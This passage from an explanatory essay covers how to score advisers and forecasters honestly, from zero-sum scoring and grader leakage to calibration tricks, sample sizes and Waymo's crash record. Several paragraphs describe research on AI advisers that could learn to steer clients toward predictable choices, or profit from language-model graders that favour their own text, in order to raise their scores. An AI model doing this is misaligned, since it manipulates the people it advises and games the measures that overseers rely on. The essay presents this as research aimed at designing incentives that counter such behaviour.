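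Shares require a measure of what the client wants, which is simple for a firm that wants profit but very hard for a patient deciding on surgery. Hudson adds that shares can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or whether the client can report it honestly. A record of clients' profits is also a poor way to compare advisers, because a mediocre consultant whose clients can choose from excellent suppliers will beat a good one whose clients can't.

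### What escapes the theorem

Somebody can often see how the rejected option would have turned out, although the theorem assumes that nobody can. A fund that an investor decided not to buy still has a published price, and a foundry that the pump maker turned down still delivers castings to other firms. If the pump maker could get those delivery records, it could score the consultant's forecasts for all the suppliers in the ordinary way.

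Randomised trials also avoid this problem. A hospital that assigns patients to two treatments by lottery sees the results of both, and can score an adviser's forecast for each. This is Chen and colleagues' method, used where randomising sacrifices little because the doctors don't yet know which treatment is worse. A firm with many similar orders could also assign them by lottery while it was still unsure about its suppliers.

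The theorem also doesn't apply to an adviser that doesn't try to raise its score. A person may just be honest. An AI system trained only on old questions, with answers its forecasts could not affect, has never gained anything by steering a client. But Hudson describes several ways score-seeking could arise anyway. A system might learn to compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. It might have learned to seek accuracy on historical questions and continue to do so in situations where it can influence the answer. And if customers keep only the advisers with the best scores, advisers that steer clients towards predictable options will survive, even if nobody designed them to do that.

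### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more advisers and pay each according to the difference between their score and the others' average. Advisers then have no reason to steer the client toward a more predictable option, because it would improve all their scores equally and leave the differences unchanged. The same payment rule also discourages exaggeration in contests.

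Suppose two consultants both say that supplier A has a 5% chance, so that the firm will sign B. Each scores a perfect 0 on B, so neither gains anything under a zero-sum rule that rewards the difference between their scores. If one switches to an honest 60%, and the firm believes the more favourable forecast for each supplier, it will sign A. The honest consultant's expected Brier score is then 0.24, compared with 0.54 for the other, and the honest consultant gains the difference. Neither can therefore rely on the other to keep lying. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best option and all the advisers forecast it honestly. Among rules that treat all advisers and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that.

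The proof assumes that the advisers all have the same information, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their theorem to several advisers, but they suppose that any adviser might know something that overturns what the others have said. In that case no adviser can be allowed to profit when the client's project fails, so a firm couldn't let its advisers bet against the project. Firms usually hire several consultants because they know different things. Two copies of one AI model come much closer to meeting Hudson's assumption.

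Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, while a simulated client used the forecasts to choose an action. The training let the networks raise their scores by influencing the client's choice. Networks scored alone became more accurate about the action the client took. But their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the client's results stopped improving. Networks scored against a rival kept improving on both of these measures. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation a network had already learned. These are toy problems with invented probabilities, so they show that the incentive can work in training but not how well it would work with real suppliers.

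Even an honest forecast can mislead if it describes the wrong outcomes. The consultant's 85% chance of on-time delivery doesn't distinguish a day's delay from a bankruptcy. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm considering replacing its software. The old system has a 30% chance of failing and the new one 25%, so a forecast of "failure" favours the new one. But most of the new system's failures would be major and most of the old system's minor, so a forecast that separates the two favours keeping the old system.

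Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can in general give a single adviser the right incentive to point out such distinctions. The simplest summary has to earn the highest score when it is good enough, so an adviser could also give that summary when it isn't good enough, because the client can't see what is missing. Adding a second adviser solves the problem in their model. The first adviser proposes which outcomes to distinguish and earns more for a simpler list. The second may split the list further, and takes a large payment from the first if the extra detail changes the client's decision. The first adviser therefore leaves out only details that would not change the decision. In one application, language models used the method to pick a few software tests that let a weaker model judge which of two programs was better.

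### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

A forecast can influence its outcome even when nobody is choosing between options. If a foundry's bank hears that the consultant expects the foundry to deliver late, it may cut the foundry's credit, which may make the deliveries late. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about what will happen once the forecast is public.

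There may be more than one honest forecast. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts would be exactly right if the newspaper printed it. The table gives the expected Brier score for these and two other forecasts.

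| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer forecasting a 10% chance of a run to forecasting 90%, even though the 10% forecast probably leaves the bank safe and the 90% forecast probably ruins it. The forecaster gets the best score by saying that a run is certain, which is false but makes a run almost certain.

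Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are normal. Every proper scoring rule has situations in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, and under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, this is almost always so. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as anyone likes, but it would have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, perhaps with millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee more than a limited degree of honesty.

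The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has, and a consultant whose forecasts stay in the pump maker's files has much less influence than a newspaper. In simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. This figure is only a rough guide, because the simulated situations responded to forecasts in a simple linear way.

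A different training method can remove the system's motive to influence the outcome. The developer lets the forecast take effect, observes the results, and adjusts the forecast to fit them as though they were fixed, so the system is never rewarded for changing them. Under suitable conditions, repeating this produces an honest forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both end up honest, but the bank's fate depends on where training happened to start.

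### Advisers who can sway the grader

Every scored record also needs someone to decide what happened. For example, it may be unclear whether a delivery was "on time" if half the castings arrive on Friday and the rest on Monday. If the consultant writes the delivery summary that the firm uses for scoring, a more favorable summary may raise the consultant's score.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the client's decision but never the answer key used to grade it. The paper compares the grader in use with a reference grader that the adviser's report can't influence except through the client's decision. Honest advice remains the adviser's best policy if

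m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is the margin for honesty, the least that any dishonest report would cost the adviser in expected payment under the reference grader. D is the adviser's outside interest, the most the adviser could gain elsewhere by swaying the decision, for example through a commission. L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments, and ε is the leakage, the largest difference in the probability of any verdict between the actual grader and the reference grader. The 2 is there because the actual grader might grade an honest report too low and a dishonest one too high.

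Suppose the consultant believes a foundry has a 60% chance of delivering on time and can report either 60% or 90%. The pump maker deducts $100 per point of Brier score, so the lie costs the consultant an expected $9, and L is at most $100. The foundry offers a $5 commission for the lie. The condition becomes 9 > 5 + 200ε, which guarantees honesty as long as the leakage is below two percentage points. Above that level, the consultant may still report honestly, but the condition no longer guarantees it. The 200 is twice the $100 limit on L, and Della Penna shows with a worst-case example that no multiplier smaller than 2 would work in general.

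Paying more helps the firm if the leakage is small, because multiplying every deduction by ten raises m and L tenfold but leaves the commission at $5. At a leakage of 5%, however, 2Lε is $10, which already exceeds the $9 margin. Larger payments then raise the reward for manipulating the grader as fast as the reward for honesty, so no amount of money restores the guarantee.

Random audits work better. If the firm uses the reference grader for a share of its orders, the leakage shrinks in proportion. With 5% leakage and the $5 commission, it would have to audit more than 60% of orders. The firm must keep the consultant from predicting or influencing which orders it audits, or the consultant will lie about the others. The firm could also try to cancel the outside interest directly. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier designed scoring rules that compensate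 an adviser for any personal loss from the client's decision. The pump maker could use such a rule only if it knew about the commission.

Leakage matters especially when the grader is a language model. Della Penna cites evidence that such graders favour text they recognise as their own, so an AI adviser might benefit from a biased grader even if neither system was built to cheat. Calling the same model twice under different names would not solve this, but keeping the adviser's report out of the grader's instructions would help.

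### Questions that never settle

Some advice cannot be scored against an outcome. If a firm signs with supplier B, nobody will ever know whether supplier A would have delivered, and the outcome of a forecast about the next century will come too late for anyone who might want to use the score. The usual substitute is to score advisers against each other.

In peer prediction, the client scores each adviser's report by comparing it with reports from others who have looked at the same matter. If the others are honest, an adviser's own evidence is also evidence of what the others have seen, so an honest report has the best chance of matching theirs. Della Penna analyses a model in which advisers receive independent hints about a yes-or-no fact. Suppose there are eleven advisers and each hint is right 70% of the time. If the client pays each adviser for matching the majority of the other ten, an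 honest report is 32 percentage points more likely to earn the payment than the opposite report.

Paying everyone according to the group's pooled answer would give each adviser little incentive to be honest. One report among eleven rarely changes a majority, so honesty would improve an adviser's chance of payment by at most about ten percentage points. With 101 advisers, the improvement would be practically zero, while under peer prediction it would approach 40 points. The client has to grade each adviser's report against an answer that excludes that report.

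Reciprocal scoring is a related method for probability forecasts. The client asks forecasters to predict the answer that a separate group of skilled forecasters will give, and scores them with an ordinary proper scoring rule as soon as that group has answered. The client can therefore score forecasts about the year 2100 this week. If the forecasters expect the other group to reason carefully, they can usually predict its answer best by reasoning carefully themselves.

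Both methods reward agreement, which is valuable only if the others are likely to be right. Advisers can collude, or can all make the same mistake because they read the same sources. Copies of one AI model would agree very often for reasons unrelated to the truth. The methods also discourage the most valuable kind of advice, a correct warning that the other advisers have missed. If one consultant discovers that a popular foundry is about to go bankrupt, and the others still give it a 90% chance of delivering on time, the consultant will score best by predicting 90% too. The pump maker could reduce these risks by choosing a reference group of people who had already proved accurate on questions that settled.

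## Can an adviser who knows nothing earn a good record?

An adviser who knows nothing can earn a good record if the record shows only calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies. A client therefore can't treat such a record as evidence of knowledge. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring stated probabilities and frequencies as close together as anyone likes, whatever the weather does, by choosing some forecasts at random.

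The randomness is necessary. Suppose it rains on exactly the days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Any method that makes no random choices then fails badly, because it rains after every low forecast and never after a high one. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, but the theorem holds even against an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method, provided the opponent can't foresee the random choices.

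### Correcting past errors

Pomatto's Caltech lecture *Calibration and Approachability* presents a version simple enough to work by hand. Each day, the forecaster gives either a 25% or a 75% chance of rain. The aim is for rain to fall on at least half of the days given 75% and on at most half of the days given 25%. This standard is loose, but a finer scale of forecasts can tighten it.

The forecaster keeps two running counts. A is the number of dry days minus the number of rainy days among those given 75%. B is the number of rainy days minus the number of dry days among those given 25%. A positive count means that the forecast in question is missing its target. Every morning the forecaster follows these instructions:

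- If A is zero or less, say 75%.
- If A is positive but B is zero or less, say 25%.
- If both are positive, say 25% with probability A/(A + B), and otherwise say 75%.

The table follows the method through eight days.

| Day | A that morning | B that morning | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | dry |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% | rain |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% (coin toss) | rain |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 75% | rain |
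| 5 | −1 | 1 | 75% | dry |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 75% | dry |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 25% (coin toss) | dry |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 25% | dry |

It rained on two of the five days given 75% and on one of the three given 25%, so the 75% forecast narrowly misses its target. The misses stay small because the random choice plays the two counts off against each other. When both are positive and it rains, B rises by 1 with probability A/(A + B), and A falls by 1 with probability B/(A + B). The average change in A² + B² is therefore

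[A(2B + 1) + B(1 − 2A)] / (A + B) = 1.

The result is the same on a dry day. If one of the counts is zero or negative, the forecaster uses that count's forecast, which adds at most 1 to the sum (counting negative values as zero). After T days the sum therefore averages at most T, so neither count is likely to be much above √T. After 10,000 days, √T is 100 days, or 1% of the total. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that randomised methods can't in general shrink the error at a faster rate.

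*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) applies the same idea to a scale of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If one of these forecasts has so far exactly matched the frequency of rain on the days it was given, the forecaster repeats it. Otherwise, some forecast on the scale has always been too low while the next one up has been too high. Suppose it rained on 46% of the days given 40% and on 47% of the days given 50%. The errors are six points and three points, so the forecaster says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. In the long run the average error is at most five points, and a finer scale reduces it further.

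Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs the past record and predicts nothing. A consultant who had never seen a foundry could use it to forecast a foundry's delivery dates. They suggest that the method's ease may help explain why so many public forecasters are well calibrated. At FiveThirtyEight, a US website that forecast elections and sport, events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time over about 108,000 forecasts. Foster and Hart don't accuse anyone of using the trick deliberately, and they note that such forecasters are also judged by stricter measures, such as the Brier score.

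Calibrated forecasts are useful to a client even when the forecaster is ignorant. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a client who takes calibrated forecasts at face value will not, in the long run, wish they had responded to them by some other rule. The paper also proves that the calibration error vanishes under every bounded proper scoring rule, so switching to another such rule won't expose the ignorant forecaster.

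### Stricter tests

It doesn't help much for a tester to look for patterns that the ignorant forecaster has missed, for example by checking the frequencies separately for even-numbered days or for days after rain. According to the survey by Foster and Vohra, an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved a much more general result. It covers any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made along the way, and that someone who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. A forecaster who knows only how such a test works can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever happens and however much data the tester collects.

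The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass, because the test passes true experts. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do almost as well without the announcement by choosing a theory at random from a suitable mixture. The proof shows that this mixture exists, but it can be hard to find. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so difficult that much commercial encryption relies on it.

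There are tests that nobody can fool. They require the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for each day given every possible history up to then. Forecasting whether it will rain on each of ten days requires 1,023 probabilities, and thirty days require more than a billion. A computer model could supply them on demand, but a human consultant could not.

Pomatto illustrates one of these tests with white and black swans. The tester picks a number n large enough that, under the theory, there is less than a 1% chance of seeing n white swans in a row and then, sooner or later, a black one. The tester rejects the theory only if this happens, so a true expert is very unlikely to fail. A forecaster who picks at random among several false theories can't be sure of passing, because a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one would lead the tester to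 reject any of them.

But the black swan may take any length of time to appear. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), by Olszewski and Sandroni, shows that every test that reliably passes true experts has this weakness. An ignorant forecaster can pick any number of days in advance and very probably go that long without failing. Pomatto adds that a test that ignorant forecasters can't fool keeps them away only if they lose something by failing it. In his model, they gain by passing, lose by failing and get nothing if they stay out, so the test still depends on a stake.

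A tester who rules out some possibilities in advance can do better. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing generally works if the tester starts with beliefs about what the true probabilities might be and accepts a small chance, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

### Comparing two forecasters

Clients can usually choose between advisers, and finding the better of two forecasters is much easier than certifying one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired certainty, within a fixed time. The test needs only the forecasts actually made.

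Comparing two forecasters' log scores amounts to comparing the probabilities they gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster says 90% or 10% each day, correctly, and the other always says 50%. If the outcome the first called likelier happens on 18 of 20 days, the first gave the whole sequence a probability about 1,600 times as high as the second did (1.8¹⁸ × 0.2²).

Suppose a coin toss each night sets the next day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. A lone forecaster who always says 50% can't be faulted, because that is the correct chance for anyone who hasn't seen the coin. But if a rival who has seen it gives the correct 90% or 10% each day, the first forecaster's ignorance becomes obvious.

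In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test, which Foster and Vohra describe in their survey. It checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. If it rains on 90% of the days when one forecaster says 50% and the other says 90%, the first forecaster fails. An ignorant forecaster can't plan for this test without knowing what the rival will say.

If neither forecaster knows the truth, however, both can pass a comparative test with false forecasts. The pump maker can therefore learn from a comparison which of two consultants is better without learning whether either is good.

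The Brier score lets testers compare forecasters without setting pass marks. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) argues that testers should use it to identify experts because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can forecast a 90% chance of rain after the first wet day and 10% after the second. If the pattern holds nine times in ten, those forecasts score 0.09 on average, while 50% would score 0.25. The ignorant forecaster in the table scored 0.31 over the eight days, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

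An adviser who knows nothing can still copy someone else's discrimination. Foster and Hart show how to replace any published forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the copier forecasts 40% whenever the original forecast is 70%. Over time, the copier's Brier score will match or beat the original's, by as much as the original's calibration error. The overconfident consultant described earlier, who said 100% or 20%, scored 0.16. Someone who knew nothing about foundries could copy those forecasts this way and approach 0.13. An AI forecaster that stays close to market prices may be doing something similar.

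The remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone can see the others. *Short-term Forecasting of the Prevalence of Trachoma* compared forecasts of an eye infection from a modeller, a statistician and 15 experts, none of whom had seen the final results or one another's forecasts. It scored all the forecasts the same way.

When no second forecaster is available, a benchmark can replace the rival, but the tester has to look at how far the forecaster's score exceeds the benchmark's. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto 2019) describes a test that passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times and the benchmark treats all 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible and spread its probability over the other 1,023. The forecaster then passes unless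 that sequence comes up, which gives a 1,023/1,024 probability of passing. But passing this way improves the total log score by only about 0.001, and if the "impossible" sequence occurs, the score falls to minus infinity.

### What this means for real records

The theorems describe what an ignorant forecaster can guarantee in the worst case. They don't imply that real forecasters with good records are ignorant, or that an ignorant consultant could easily match a skilled one's Brier score. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, no method has an expected score better than 0.25. The error-correcting method also relies on feedback from earlier forecasts, so it would be useless to a consultant who had to forecast two hundred deliveries on the same morning.

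They do imply that a calibration chart alone is weak evidence of knowledge. The pump maker should ask how much the consultant's forecasts differ between foundries, and whether those differences improved the score. It should also be wary of any certificate that shows only that an adviser passed.

### Ordinary tricks

Few dishonest advisers would use this mathematics, because there are easier ways to improve a record. One is to choose easy questions, for example by forecasting only for foundries known to be punctual. The pump maker can prevent this by setting the questions itself and publishing a baseline forecast for each one. If the consultant skips a question, the pump maker can enter the baseline instead.

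Real experts can also score worse than a simple baseline. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast the results of repeated laboratory studies. Their average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. There were only five repeat studies, and all of them failed to reproduce the original results, so shared optimism about a handful of cases could account for much of the bad score.

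A track record also depends on the period it covers. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared experts with an "unskilled" forecaster. In predicting the number of new cases in the coming week, the median expert did worse than the unskilled forecaster in the first five surveys but better in seven of the last eight. Publishing only the later surveys would make the experts look much better than the full record does.

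An adviser can also protect a record with vague words, such as the pundits' "might", so the firm should insist on a probability, a deadline and a written definition of "on time". Someone with no stake in the score should decide what happened, since even a clear definition can leave room for argument.

Advisers can substantially improve their scores by deleting failures. The consultant in the earlier comparison who said 80% for all 200 orders scored 0.16, no better than the baseline. By quietly removing 20 of the 40 late orders, that consultant could lower the score to 0.107, which beats the skilled consultant's 0.13. To prevent this, the consultant should lodge every forecast with someone else, who dates and locks it before the outcome is known. The final score should count every lodged forecast, including any the consultant later withdrew. The lock also prevents anyone from adding successful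 forecasts afterwards.

An adviser can also delete whole records. If 1,024 people each guess ten tosses of a fair coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so on average one will have a perfect record. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. A single operator with 1,024 accounts can guarantee a perfect record by giving each account a different sequence of guesses, then close the other 1,023 accounts and advertise the perfect one. If every account gave each of its guesses a probability of 100%, that account would have a perfect Brier score of 0, while the average across all the accounts would be 0.5.

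Clients can't detect the trick from the surviving record, even if the operator dated and locked every forecast, because the evidence is in the closed accounts. They need a register that lists each account when it opens and shows who owns it, so that they can count all of an owner's records together. Without one, they can test the survivor on new questions, because its chance of guessing the next ten tosses correctly is again 1 in 1,024.

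An adviser with a bad record may start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem in a large population whose members meet at random and can change identity whenever they like. Cooperation can survive in the model if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations. The dues give people a reason to protect a good name. If clients paid new consultants half the usual $10,000 fee for their first ten jobs, for example, a consultant who abandoned a bad record would lose $50,000. Those dues are a stake, and without them the score would do little to deter a consultant who could change names for free.

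Honest newcomers also have to accept worse treatment until they build a record, because clients can't tell them from cheats who have changed names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in their model no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. Developers of AI advisers also start new records whenever they release a new version, usually for honest reasons, and clients again have to decide how much to trust a system with no history. For human advisers, clients could partly avoid this problem by tying each record to a legal identity or professional licence, so that a consultant who changed the business's name would keep the old score.

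## How many cases separate skill from luck, and what of rare disasters?

Even a complete record of honest forecasts can mislead if it is short. Suppose two consultants forecast the same orders and finish with average Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.16. The first may be more skilled, or may have been lucky on a few orders. More orders would help the pump maker tell which, and a standard formula roughly estimates how many it needs.

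For each order, subtract one consultant's Brier score from the other's. Let g be the true average gap, the one that would emerge after very many orders, and let s be the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from order to order. Over n orders, luck typically moves the average difference by s/√n. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 times that amount, because luck alone would produce such a large gap only 5% of the time. A gap of g reaches this level when

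n = (1.96 × s / g)².

If g is 0.01 and s is 0.15 (illustrative figures), n is about 860 orders. With that many, the firm has only an even chance of a significant result, because the gap it observes is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives the number needed for an 80% chance, about 1,760 orders. If the true gap were half as large, the firm would need four times as many.

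Larger differences in skill take far fewer cases to detect. The consultant in the earlier example who said 90% or 50% beat the one who always said 80% by 0.03. The differences between their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the gap just reaches statistical significance after about 110 orders, and 230 orders give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Scoring both consultants on the same orders reduces these numbers, because a surprising result tends to hurt both of them. MacKay shows that the role of luck in the comparison depends on how far apart the two sets of forecasts are. If they typically differ by ten percentage points, s is at most about 0.1, and a gap of 0.02 over 100 questions would be hard to attribute to luck. MacKay won his department's 64-match World Cup tournament by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. He estimates that the scores could place the leading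 players only to within three to five ranks.

### Picking the winner of a large contest

A client who hires the top name in a ranking is more likely to be rewarding luck when the ranking is long. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. On each question, a forecaster gave the true probability plus or minus their typical error, at random. When only two forecasters competed, one with a typical error of 10 points beat one with 15 points 78% of the time. Yet the winner of the full contest was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate forecaster never won.

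The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The less accurate ones differed more from one another, and a few made errors that happened to lean towards what occurred. Suppose all 100 questions are fair coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and the Brier scores add up to exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects a total of 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of such contestants, at least one almost certainly will beat the perfect forecaster. The lottery prizes and proportional payments described earlier would not fix this, because nobody in this contest exaggerates to win.

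The result is strongest when some contestants are extremely accurate. When Aldous added 15 points to everyone's typical error, the better forecasters won more often than the worse ones, though less reliably than most people would guess. His model also assumes independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction, so a real contest may produce fewer lucky outliers. The pump maker could still protect itself by using a ranking only to draw up a shortlist, then scoring those consultants on new orders.

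Past accuracy predicts later accuracy imperfectly. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored in 2018 and 2019. They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured each forecaster's accuracy in both. A correlation of 1 between the halves would mean that early accuracy predicted later accuracy perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help. Among 326 volunteers in the first season, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy. Among 547 paid online workers in the second, it was between 0.54 and 0.66. The average volunteer forecast 14 questions and the average worker 55, which may explain some of the difference.

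Short records were still useful. Once 20 of the tournament's questions had settled, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence tests, a political quiz and education did. In the first season, though, the number of forecasts a person had made was initially the most useful part of that performance, and accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions. Giving more weight to forecasters with better estimated skill lowered the Brier score of the group's combined forecast by about 12% in the first season and 4% in the second.

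Himmelstein and colleagues also found that past scores were a better guide to skill when adjusted for question difficulty and timing. In the first season, the adjusted measure had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on later questions, compared with 0.28 for a plain average of past scores. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, and a question gets easier as its deadline approaches, so a consultant who forecasts a delivery the day before it is due should get less credit than one who forecasts it three months ahead.

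### When a million cases are worth a hundred

All this arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent, and deliveries often aren't. A port strike could make fifty orders late in the same week, and a consultant who failed to foresee it would lose points on all fifty because of one mistake. The effective number of cases is how many independent cases a set of correlated cases is worth as evidence. If every pair of cases has the same correlation r, it is

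n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging cancels out the luck specific to each order, but not the luck that all the orders share. With many orders, most of the remaining luck is therefore shared.

| Cases | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 167 | 67 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of cases never exceeds 1/r, however many there are. A million cases with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, although a correlation that weak would be almost impossible to notice in any pair of orders. If the differences between two consultants' scores had this correlation, no number of orders could establish the gap of 0.01 in the first example, which takes 860 independent orders.

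Shared luck does more damage to a track record when it affects more of the cases. Suppose a million orders fall into 10,000 unrelated batches of 100, and the correlation of 0.01 exists only within each batch. The batch size then replaces n in the formula's denominator, and the million orders provide as much information as about 500,000 independent ones. A local strike therefore does much less harm to a record than something that affects every order, such as several years of easy credit that kept weak foundries in business. Copies of one AI model can share errors in the same way, as discussed in a later section.

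To learn more, the pump maker needs orders from other years and industries, because another thousand from the same calm year would add very little. Comparing two consultants on the same orders also removes some of the correlation. If neither foresaw the strike, both lost about the same number of points, and the loss cancels when the firm subtracts one score from the other.

### What a record without failures can prove

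Suppose a consultant has recommended 200 foundries and none has gone bankrupt. If each had the same chance f of failing, independently of the rest, the probability of no failures in n cases would be (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 foundries, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

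With no bankruptcies among the consultant's 200 foundries, the 95% upper bound on the bankruptcy rate is 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 orders without a bankruptcy, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take 3 million. A single bankruptcy in n orders raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, which raise the same problem on a large scale. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

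Zero deaths is the best possible case. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 deaths. Safer cars would take even more miles, because the deaths needed for an estimate would be rarer.

### The driverless-car record in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly the following numbers of crashes, regardless of fault.

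| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 |
| An airbag deployed | 80 | 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

Waymo had 180 injury crashes, compared with 1,020 expected at the human benchmark rate. Luck could not plausibly explain that 82% reduction. Waymo had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the benchmark. Even after allowing for luck in such a small count, the reduction would still be at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

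Waymo reports a 100% reduction in the most serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but only in Los Angeles have its cars driven enough miles for this to be good evidence that they are safer there. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, and cars that were no safer would have none by luck less than once in 20,000 times. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, and cars that were no safer would have none about 15% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence.

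The record does not yet show that the cars kill fewer people. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate death rate. If none of the three crashes had killed anyone, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes would have been about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One fatal crash would have raised the bound to about 1.7. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the company was adding about 17 million a month. It should have passed 275 million in July, but the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and it uses a death rate for all American roads. At the same pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take more than forty years.

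A lower death rate is still likely, because whatever prevents serious injuries probably prevents many deaths too. This assumes that the cars' serious crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, and three crashes are too few to show that.

The record has several of the strengths recommended in the previous section. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal safety regulator, so it can't leave out the bad ones, and outsiders can download the data and check the results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports on a separate IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The advantage has also lasted. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported 34 airbag crashes against 159 expected over Waymo's first 96 million miles, a reduction of 79%. After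 nearly three times that distance, the reduction was 82%.

However, all these miles were driven in a limited range of conditions. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The record therefore supports the claim that the cars cause fewer injuries than average human drivers on those streets, but not that they are safer than a careful driver or would do as well on an icy motorway.

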